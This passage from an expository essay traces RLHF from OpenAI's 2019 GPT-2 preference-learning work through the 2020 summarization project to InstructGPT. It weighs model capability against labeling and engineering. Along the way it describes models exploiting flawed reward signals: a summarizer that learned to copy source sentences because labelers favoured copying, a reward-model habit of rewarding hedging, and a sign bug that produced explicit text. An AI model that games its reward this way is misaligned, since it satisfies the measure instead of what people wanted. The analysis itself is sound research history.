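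Training can also fail when the starting model has good coverage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO, needs an exponentially large number of steps to learn it. Average reward rises throughout, but at first this is because mediocre answers replace worse ones, while the best answer almost disappears. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that the starting model was too weak.

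Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong but repeatedly replace the reference model with the latest policy. In the moon example, if each round reached its optimum at $\beta=0.25$, the weaker model would go from 0.01% good answers to 0.5%, then 23%, then 94%. A single run that reached its optimum with a third of the penalty would give the same result, but each of the smaller steps is easier.

Collecting labels in batches, with new comparisons after each round, would also help, because a labeler looking at four samples would see a good answer 0.04% of the time at first, 2% after one round and 65% after two. The first round is still the hardest, because the reward model has to favour good answers after training on almost none.

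### Random errors and shared bias in labels

Errors by labelers make all of this more expensive. Suppose each label is right with probability $a$, and errors are random and independent. Count a vote for the better answer as $+1$ and a vote for the worse one as $-1$. The average vote is then $2a-1$, and the random error in the average of $n$ votes is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the error at a fixed fraction of the signal, the number of labels must grow as

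$$n\;\propto\;\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

At 60% accuracy the right-hand side is 25, and at 77% it is about 3.4, so the less accurate labelers have to supply about seven times as many labels. The ratio is closer to ten if we account for the fact that more accurate votes vary less. At 51% accuracy the right-hand side is 2,500, and at 50% no number of labels is enough.

Researchers can usually measure how often labelers agree, which differs from how often they are right. Two labelers who are each right 77% of the time, with independent errors, agree only 65% of the time.

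A project can fix random errors by spending money on more labels or on training and checking its labelers, but more labels only reinforce a bias that most labelers share. If most labelers prefer a padded moon story to a better short one, their accuracy on that comparison is below 50%. The formula gives the same value for 30% accuracy as for 70%, so the reward model learns the wrong preference as fast as it would have learned the right one. The 2019 labelers' habit of checking for copied text may have had this effect. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The remedy is clearer instructions and closer checking, or labelers who don't share the bias. A larger base model may only get better at exploiting it.

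### A threshold that depends on effort

A rough formula can combine $p$ and $a$. Suppose that a reward model needs $c$ correctly labelled comparisons containing a good answer before it can score good answers reliably. When $p$ is small, $N$ sets of four samples include about $4pN$ such comparisons, and random errors raise the number needed to $c/(2a-1)^2$. The lowest starting probability at which the method works is then

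$$p_{\min}\;\approx\;\frac{c}{4N(2a-1)^2}$$

With $c=100$, an invented figure, and 50,000 labeled sets, the threshold is about 1.3% if the labels are 60% accurate and 0.17% if they are 77% accurate. A base model that starts at 0.5% would fail with the less accurate labels and succeed with the more accurate ones, and a team that had tried only the less accurate labels might well conclude that its model was too weak. The formula leaves out partial credit, shared bias and failures of reinforcement learning, so it shows only how the threshold moves with effort, not where it was for GPT-2.

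Demonstrations help by raising $p$. They work best when the model has an ability but doesn't use it, as was apparently the case for T5-base on the story questions. They can also teach the model what they contain, as when the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B produced the quotation, which the original never did. But InstructGPT had far too few demonstrations to cover all the facts and skills that customers' requests might require. Labels add even less knowledge, because labelers only choose among answers the model has written.

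This limit matters more as tasks get harder. Suppose a good answer needs ten things to be right, and the model gets each one right independently half the time. Then $p=0.5^{10}$, about 0.1%. If a better base model gets each one right 90% of the time, $p$ is about 35%, roughly 350 times higher. On a task that needs only one thing to be right, the same improvement only raises $p$ from 50% to 90%. Raising label accuracy from 60% to 77% lowers the threshold by a factor of about seven in both cases. So careful work could plausibly make up for a weak model on simple style tasks, but the base model is likely to matter far more on long, open-ended requests. The works above don't measure $p$ for GPT-2 on the kinds of requests InstructGPT handled, so we can't tell from the theory how far below the threshold GPT-2 was.

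## From GPT-2 to GPT-3-style models: what changed between 2019 and 2020

OpenAI's 2019 project is the closest thing to a direct test of what GPT-2 could do with human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version to continue stories in a given style and to summarize, using the same algorithm for both and labels from the same company, Scale AI. It did well at continuing stories and poorly at summarizing. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models, better-trained labelers and revised code, and the method worked. They changed so much at once that it takes a close comparison of the two projects to see which changes could have mattered.

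### Style tasks

For the style tasks, GPT-2 read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens, about a sentence. Labelers picked the happiest of four continuations or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police counter where a constable is studying some papers. In the untuned model's continuation, one of them asked to speak to an officer. In one continuation from the model trained for happiness, the constable stood up and smiled, "obviously pleased to see them".

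Labelers preferred text from models tuned on 5,000 of these choices to the untuned model's text 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models tuned on 20,000 choices did no better. The happiness model also beat a version trained on an automatic sentiment classifier's scores in 77% of comparisons, so people's choices contained information that the scores did not.

OpenAI's code for these tasks was basically sound. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) rebuilt it and got almost the same learning curves. But small details mattered. When the Hugging Face team didn't divide the model's raw token scores by the sampling temperature, the policy drifted from its starting point too fast and performed worse.

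The labels were inconsistent. On the happiness task, two of the paper's authors chose the same continuation 62% of the time, an author and a labeler 44%, and two labelers 38%. Random choice among the four options would produce 25% agreement. GPT-2 still learned the style, so noisy labels alone can't explain why it failed at summaries.

### A summarizer that copied

The summarization tasks used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the sites' highlights as reference summaries. OpenAI collected about 60,000 choices for each main model.

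"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" collected most of its human judgements of summaries online, meaning during training. As the policy changed, labelers judged its latest summaries, typically within 30 minutes, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. This took a lot of work, but labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained only on judgements of untuned GPT-2's summaries, by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news.

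Labelers preferred the summarizer's output to the human reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source text, and Ziegler and colleagues called it a "smart copier". Given an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, it reproduced two of the article's sentences. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), reports how often each model copied. The researchers also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for accuracy.

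| Model | Sentences copied whole: Reddit / news | Accurate summaries out of 30: Reddit / news |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| Human feedback only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

The copying model selected sentences with some skill. It repeated the first three words of 28% of all Reddit posts, but only 0.2% of those that opened with a greeting or a filler such as "okay". The untuned model also skipped these openings, so the copying model may not have learned to do this from human feedback.

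Copying is an easy way to write an accurate summary, since a sentence taken from the article usually stays true. Labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training made it copy more.

That explains why labelers preferred the model that copied to models that made things up, but not why they preferred it to summaries written by people. They even chose the first three sentences of the source text over the human summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The researchers, however, found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They concluded that labelers who wanted to work quickly had been following a rule: "if the summary copies, then select it."

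The agreement figures fit this explanation. For Reddit summaries, two authors made the same choice 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and an author and a labeler 38%. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between authors and labelers, but the detailed table in its appendix shows that it is the rate between two labelers.) Labelers therefore agreed with each other more than with the authors, the reverse of the happiness task. A rule that labelers shared and the authors didn't would produce this difference, but the authors labeled only 100 queries per task, so it could also be chance.

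### Evidence for both explanations in one experiment

The last row of the table is the best evidence that GPT-2 was too weak. When human-feedback training started from a supervised model, the resulting model mostly used its own words but got facts wrong, swapping names and merging sentences that didn't belong together. Human feedback raised the number of accurate summaries only from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news. With 30 summaries per model, neither gain can be distinguished from luck. GPT-2 could summarize accurately by copying, but it seems it could not do so reliably in its own words.

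This argument holds only if the labels rewarded accurate paraphrase, and they probably didn't. Labelers preferred the pure copier to the model with the supervised start 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news. If they were looking for copied sentences instead of checking facts, the reward model had little chance to learn which paraphrases were true. Human feedback also made the supervised model copy about twice as often on both datasets, so the labels pushed GPT-2 toward copying from either starting point.

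Accurate paraphrases were not very rare either. The supervised model wrote accurate Reddit summaries 8 times out of 30, and it copied almost no sentences. If its chance of success was the same on every post, a set of four samples would include at least one accurate summary about 71% of the time. Careful labelers would therefore have found plenty to reward, unlike with a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

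But a good summary also has to include the right points, so the share of good summaries was lower than the share of accurate ones. The reward model, also a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, had to detect when a summary swapped two names. Better labels would probably have improved GPT-2's summaries, but these figures can't show by how much.

Ziegler and colleagues thought that data quality was the limiting factor and that online collection had made it worse. Scale checked its freelancers by mixing in questions with trusted answers. Those questions used summaries from untuned GPT-2, so they looked less like the real ones as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's labels. More of these labels did not reliably help. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the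 time, though differences between training runs could explain that result.

The project also had ordinary software bugs. One reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was trained to do the opposite of what labelers wanted while still writing natural language. OpenAI had told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The bug was an engineering failure, but it also shows that the algorithm could change GPT-2's behaviour drastically when the reward was clear and the target was a matter of style.

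The authors had no run with better labels for comparison, so their conclusion was an informed judgement. They planned to replace online label collection with large batches, which would leave time to check the labels before training on them.

### The 2020 project

Stiennon and colleagues carried out that plan and rebuilt the labeling process around it. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. The contractors therefore had one less reason to rush.

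New labelers began with paid training. They compared summaries, and after some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For each real comparison, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, which exposed summaries that sounded fine but were ambiguous. The labeler then read the post and marked a preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement. Researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

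In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on summaries from a supervised model, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labelers thus matched the researchers' own rate of agreement, which they had fallen far below in 2019. This is a fairer comparison than 77% against the 38% of 2019, which would exaggerate the improvement. Labelers chose between two summaries in 2020, so chance alone would give 50% agreement, but with four options in 2019 it gave only 25%.

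A rough correction for chance points the same way. Let $a$ be the agreement rate and $c$ the rate expected by chance. The share of the possible improvement over chance is then

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Chance-corrected agreement between two researchers was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, so the task seems to have stayed about equally ambiguous. Agreement between a researcher and a labeler rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The correction can't make the two years' choice formats fully equivalent, but a change this large is hard to attribute to the difference in format.

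The team tried to clean the labels further by leaving out workers with lower agreement or comparisons marked with low confidence, but the reward model did not improve. This makes sense if the main problem in 2019 was a bias that labelers shared. Once labelers were judging by the right criteria, the remaining errors were mostly random, and keeping the extra labels was worth the noise.

The models had also changed in both size and training data. GPT-2 had trained only on WebText, a collection of web pages. The new models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, also trained on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, an archive of the web, for a total of 200 to 300 billion tokens. For the summarization task, the team started with about 3 million Reddit posts and removed duplicates, posts on unsuitable topics, and posts from forums that a general reader would not understand. It kept 123,169 posts with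 summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

The one important change to the reinforcement learning code was to give the value function its own network. The value function is a running estimate of how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to earn, which PPO needs to tell which answers beat expectations. In 2019 the same network wrote the text and made this estimate, so early training of the estimate could damage the model's ability to write. The separate network used in 2020 started as a copy of the reward model and required more memory. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, or 320 graphics processors running for a day.

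Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a supervised model about ten times as large, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, it was about 70%, or 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. 45% of that model's summaries received the top score of 7, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. The largest improvement over supervised models was in how much of the important information the summaries covered. In one post, a nervous young man asked for advice about a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary included that he was going there with a girl he had met a few days earlier. The summary from the model trained on human feedback also included that it was his first ever date, that they would cycle there, and that he was nervous.

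The win rate against human summaries fell from 96% in 2019 to 61% or 70% in 2020, but this drop is not good evidence that the models got worse, because the 2019 figure came from labelers whose standard the researchers rejected. In the final 2020 evaluations, labelers and researchers agreed 73% of the time, as often as labelers agreed with each other.

### Signs that the labels mattered

In 2019 labelers nearly always preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human summary, but in 2020 labelers rated similar simple copying methods poorly on Reddit posts. A better language model can't explain the reversal, because copying sentences doesn't require one. The 2020 team had filtered out some of the worst human summaries and set a tighter length limit, which may explain part of the change, but the most likely main cause is better guidance for labelers.

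For news articles, however, the 2020 labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average against 5.5. From 143 of these comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 in which labelers had most strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, often because its original readers would have seen the headline. In 10, it added information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgements were reasonable, so OpenAI may have been too hard on its 2019 labelers on news.

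Training on the new labels also no longer pushed models strongly toward copying. In 2019, human feedback had doubled whole-sentence copying even when training started from a supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues measured the overlap in word pairs between each Reddit summary and its post. Human feedback raised the overlap from 49% to 53% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and lowered it from 49% to 46% in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The 2019 and 2020 measures differ, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable.

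The difference between the two 2020 models may slightly support the capability account. They learned from the same comparisons, and only the larger one copied less after training. On news articles, which neither had trained on, overlap also rose in the smaller model and fell in the larger one. A more capable model may be better at satisfying labelers in its own words. But there is only one final model of each size, so the difference could be an accident of training.

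### The changes side by side

| Change | 2019 | 2020 | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | The larger 2020 model did better, but its reward model and value network were larger too |
| Pretraining text | WebText | WebText, Common Crawl, books, Wikipedia | None |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Untuned GPT-2 in the main summary runs | Supervised model | In 2019, a supervised start meant less copying and less accuracy |
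| Reddit comparisons | About 60,000 choices among four | 64,832 choices between two | In 2019, no clear gain from 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Collection | Online | Repeated large batches | In 2019, online beat one batch from the untuned model; nobody compared it with repeated batches |
| Labelers | Freelancers working through Scale | About 80 contractors, with training and regular feedback | None |
| Labeler–researcher agreement on Reddit | 38%, with chance at 25% | 77%, with chance at 50% | Not directly comparable |
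| Value function | Same network as the policy | Separate network | In 2020, the separate network earned clearly more reward |
| Posts and summaries | Summaries of up to 75 tokens | Filtered posts, summaries under 48 tokens | None |

The number of labels was probably not decisive. OpenAI's 2020 post lists more feedback data among the improvements, but the total was only slightly higher than in 2019. Each 2019 label was a choice among four summaries, which shows that one beat three others. The 2019 labels therefore contained about 180,000 pairwise results, nearly three times as many as the 2020 labels, though their quality was lower.

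The separate value network is the only change in the table that the 2020 team tested in isolation. It clearly helped PPO earn more reward, but the team measured this with the reward model's score, not human judgments. Another result suggests that the algorithm was less important than the reward model. Labelers judged summaries from PPO and from best-of-N sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning, to be about equally good when the two sets had the same average score. A project with a good reward model could therefore do without PPO by generating many candidates for each answer.

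The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback outperformed a supervised model ten times its size, but both models date from 2020, so the comparison doesn't explain why human feedback worked better in 2020 than in 2019. It may also slightly overstate the benefit of human feedback. The supervised models imitated summaries by Reddit users, some of whom were careless. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours on comparisons and could not spend as many on writing good examples for a supervised model to imitate. The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related concern in *on learning to summarize*, arguing that it was no surprise the final judges liked the model trained on their preferences, since they were the same labelers who had supplied the training data.

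Readers at the time couldn't settle the question either. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer saw little new beyond a "larger and better-engineered model" and the move away from online labels. Another asked for a direct comparison with the 2019 system, which the final paper doesn't include. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's post, someone suggested that the KL penalty had made the difference, but another commenter pointed out that the 2019 project had used one too. That left better labels and bigger models as the leading explanations.

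The commenter, the writer Gwern Branwen, favoured bigger models and had tried OpenAI's 2019 code. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the experiment. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern used the code to train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to write folk tunes in a text notation. After about 7,400 ratings, Gwern compared tuned and untuned samples without knowing which was which, and the tuned ones won only 93 of 210 comparisons.

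Poor labeling probably wasn't to blame, because Gwern did the labeling and the model was supposed to learn Gwern's own taste. Gwern suspected that the reward model was too small to pick up a subtle preference from so few examples, and thought larger models worked better because they needed fewer. This is a fair argument for the capability account, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The model was a sixth the size of the one in OpenAI's paper, and Gwern had about an eighth as many ratings as OpenAI had used for summaries. The code also replaced the reward model's score with a fixed −1 for any sample without a full stop, a rule meant for English sentences. Folk tunes in this notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got the same score and the model could learn nothing until Gwern found the rule and removed it.

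The smallest model that OpenAI reported as a success had 1.3 billion parameters, only 1.7 times as many as the GPT-2 of 2019. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 pattern of results with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, so the pattern didn't depend on something only OpenAI had. If there is a capability threshold for learning to summarize Reddit posts from good labels, it is no higher than the ability of that 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is evidence against the view that the method needed a model on the scale of GPT-3. But it doesn't show that GPT-2 was above the threshold, because the newer model had also learned from much more varied text and may have been more capable than its size suggests.

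OpenAI could have helped to settle this by running reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-2 with the 2020 project's final labels and code. The project's first supervised model had 750 million parameters, almost the same as GPT-2 in 2019, and its summaries appeared in the first 10,790 comparisons that labelers made. But the paper lists no reinforcement learning run on a model that small. A score near the 1.3-billion-parameter model's 61% would have pointed strongly to engineering, while fluent summaries full of swapped names would have pointed to capability.

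## InstructGPT: a small tuned model against a large untuned one

The 2020 project worked on one narrow task. For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method to whatever its customers asked for, using GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the outputs of the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This seems to be strong evidence for the engineering account, since careful training improved the outputs more than a roughly 135-fold increase in size did. How strong it is depends on what the training involved and on how hard GPT-3 was to beat.

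### Labelers and prompts

About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, looking for a grade of 6. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. As in 2020, new labelers received training and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

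The labelers who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Researchers had agreed with each other about as often on summaries in 2020, though these requests were far more varied. If every comparison has a right answer and errors are independent, two people who agree this often are each right about 84% of the time. A second group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. The screening test may therefore not be what made the labels consistent.

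The second group also helps answer an objection to the 2020 results, that judges will tend to like a model trained on their own preferences. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had supplied the training data did. In a related test, the researchers split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, so most of what they had learned also applied to other labelers.

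The prompts came from different places at each stage of training:

| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 |

Each prompt had several ranked answers, so the reward model's 33,207 prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties. The 2020 project had 64,832 pairs. At first, the researchers shuffled the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together, which also took less computation.

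Customers had rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first prompts. OpenAI used these to train an early supervised model, which it offered to customers in early 2021. It then collected most of the later prompts, with customers' knowledge, from what they typed into that model's test page. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer.

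This part of the engineering depended on capability. To collect realistic requests, OpenAI needed a model good enough that people would use it for their work. The GPT-2 team could hardly have done the same in 2019, however careful it was. The variety of requests may have mattered a great deal. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its feedback data. According to Andresen's report on a talk at Scale AI (*OpenAI's InstructGPT*, 2022), the paper's lead author, Long Ouyang, suspected that these abilities came from the range of uses customers had for the models.

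### The reward model, the pretraining mix and the cost

InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted labelers' choices better, but its training was unstable, which made it a poor starting point for PPO's value function. In early experiments, policies trained with the smaller reward models were equally strong.

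Using one reward model for every policy size makes the comparison between sizes cleaner than in 2020, when the reward model grew along with the policy. But it also means the smallest policy was trained with a reward model more than four times its size. In the 2020 project, each doubling of the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model would have been about 4 points less accurate than the one OpenAI used.

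The researchers also had to deal with the alignment tax. After ordinary PPO, the 175-billion-parameter model's score on SQuADv2, a test of questions about short passages, fell from 69.8 to 52.0 out of 100. Its score for translating French into English fell from 39.9 to 26.6. The remedy, which the paper calls PPO-ptx, adds ordinary text prediction to the objective:

$$J_{\mathrm{ptx}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

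$J(\pi)$ is the average penalised reward from before, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training data $D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term, which rewards the policy for giving high probability to ordinary text. Adding this term brought the SQuADv2 score back to 69.9 and the translation score to 36.8, with little effect on labelers' preferences. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means the models trained this way.

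A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value of 0.02, and the performance losses remained. They did much of this tuning on the smallest model, and the value of $\gamma$ they settled on, 27.8, worked at all three sizes. Small models were therefore useful for working out the training method.

The final training runs used little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and PPO-ptx took 60, so the two later stages added about 1.8%. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, the project also used about 20,000 hours of human feedback.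 Divided equally among 40 contractors, that is 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work.

The paper concluded that OpenAI would gain more from investing further in aligning its existing models than from training larger ones, at least for its customers' requests. Ouyang made a similar point in his talk at Scale AI, which sells labeling. But both were discussing how to spend additional money in 2022, when OpenAI had already paid for GPT-3. If the method needs a capable base model, labels will seem like good value to a company that already has one. The same 20,000 hours might have achieved much less at a company that had only GPT-2.

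### Results by size

Ouyang and colleagues scored each model by how often labelers preferred its output to that of the supervised 175-billion-parameter model. They plotted the scores for three model sizes and printed few of the values, but the order of the methods is clear. Untuned GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (some worked examples placed before the request), then supervised fine-tuning, then PPO. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT scored 73.4%, compared with 50% by definition for the supervised model.

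In direct comparisons at that size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of cases and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the team kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. That prompt nearly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%, without changing its parameters. GPT-3 evidently lost partly because it failed to identify what people wanted.

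The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had this prompt. Customers had written the test requests for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tried requests customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

Any capability threshold for beating an untuned model on open-ended requests is therefore no higher than the ability of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, given this recipe and a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The smallest successful summarizer of 2020 was the same size, but it had only one task to learn. Like the summarization results, this doesn't show whether GPT-2 was above or below the threshold.

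The results may also slightly understate the value of a larger policy. The researchers tried learning rates (the size of each training step) across a tenfold range for the two smaller models, but could try only two rates for the largest, so its training was probably less well tuned.

### Why GPT-3 was easy to beat

Examples in the paper show how badly the untuned model could fail. When a labeler asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini, GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it offered four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

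As with the moon prompt, almost any real attempt at the task is better than such answers. Even the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did attempt the shopping list, did not do it well. It began with the same baking instruction, then made up quantities and included a cup of chopped zucchini pulp, which the cook is supposed to scoop out of the zucchini.

GPT-3 tried to answer the question about the code roughly half the time, so $p$ in the earlier theory was about 0.5 for attempting that task. At that rate, a set of four answers would include at least one attempt 94% of the time, and labelers would usually have an attempt to reward. Training only had to make GPT-3 do nearly always what it already did often. This fits OpenAI's view that the process mostly unlocked existing abilities. However, attempting an answer is easier than getting it right, and the paper notes that InstructGPT's own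 answer about the code was not quite correct.

Benchmarks give a better idea of what the small model could do. In the scores below, higher is better. Each test prompt included worked examples, which demonstrated the task even to the untuned models.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
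| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

Human feedback changed most of these scores by only a few points, while the larger models scored far higher than the smaller ones. The model that labelers preferred was therefore much less capable than the one it beat. Customers' requests required some of the same skills, but mostly they required the model to treat the request as a task to carry out. These figures support the capability account's claim that pretraining supplies the ability, even though the preference result seems to favour engineering.

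The truthfulness results are harder to interpret. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, people judged most of the PPO models to be modestly more truthful and informative than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size. This happened only in the version with the pretraining mix, so the extra web text may have pulled the small model back toward the misconceptions found there. Small models may also lack the knowledge to benefit from tuning, but that alone would not explain why only this version did worse.

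When a task required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures pool all three model sizes, so they don't show how reliable the smallest model was. OpenAI had given helpfulness priority when collecting the training data, but for the final evaluation it told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Labelers still preferred the small model to GPT-3, which counts in its favour, although GPT-3 was not very truthful either.

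Even the largest InstructGPT made mistakes that came from its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that "some experts believe" the practice helps the brain. The researchers thought the training data had too few questions with false premises. When asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, the model gave no prediction, citing too many unknown factors. The researchers had told labelers to reward appropriate uncertainty and suspected that the reward model had learned to give hedging high scores in general. Different data might have fixed these faults, but a larger base model probably would not have.

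### The same GPT-3 with different training data

The paper's best evidence for engineering is a comparison that used the same base model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks with instructions, Google's FLAN and the BigScience research collaboration's T0. They trained on about 900,000 examples from each, about 70 times the number of demonstrations in their own supervised data, and used the reward model to pick the best version.

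| Tuned 175B model | Preferred to the supervised baseline | InstructGPT preferred to it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% | – |
| Supervised on OpenAI's demonstrations | 50% by definition | 73.4% |
| Supervised on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| Supervised on T0 | 26.8% | 79% |

The figures for FLAN and T0 are easy to swap because the introduction to Ouyang and colleagues' paper names the models in one order and gives their percentages in the other. The two figures are also too close to rank the models with confidence. The NeurIPS version of the paper omits the percentages in the first column and calls both models "slightly worse" than the supervised baseline, which understates the gap, since they lost about 70% of comparisons.

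The gap between 73.4% and 29.8% reflects both InstructGPT's different data and its further stage of training. The supervised baseline separates the two effects. Replacing FLAN with OpenAI's demonstrations raises the win rate from 29.8% to 50%, and adding comparisons and PPO raises it to 73.4%. Better examples to imitate therefore raised the win rate about as much as the human-feedback training that followed.

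Even this division isn't exact, because the preference stages also used prompts that better matched customers' requests. Almost 90% of the demonstration prompts came from labelers, and half of the answers to those prompts were no longer than 18 tokens. Customers supplied most of the reward model's prompts and all of PPO's. With more demonstrations on customers' requests, the supervised model might have been harder to beat.

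The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. If preferences followed a single scale, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then based on the figures in the first column, InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time. In the direct comparison, it won 78% of the time. The advantage is large either way, but indirect comparisons through a shared baseline can exaggerate it.

The FLAN and T0 models, which were tuned on public data, did only about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt that had taken an hour to find. The researchers thought this was because public collections favour tasks a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, which were mostly open-ended. More of the same data would probably not have helped, because the reward model's scores for the tuned models' answers stopped improving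 after about 400,000 training examples.

The test favoured OpenAI's data because the test requests came from the same service as most of OpenAI's training prompts. FLAN and T0 might have done better on tasks like their own. But a product has to serve its users, and a capable base model and a very large training set were not enough for that. This result doesn't fit the simplest version of the capability account, in which any reasonable training brings out what a strong model can do.

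The exact algorithm may have mattered less than the data. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022, it offered updated models that used the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". However, all of the data comparisons used the largest GPT-3, so they don't show how much good data can help a weak model. In FLAN's own experiments, its data had helped large models but not small ones.

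## Experiments that vary model size

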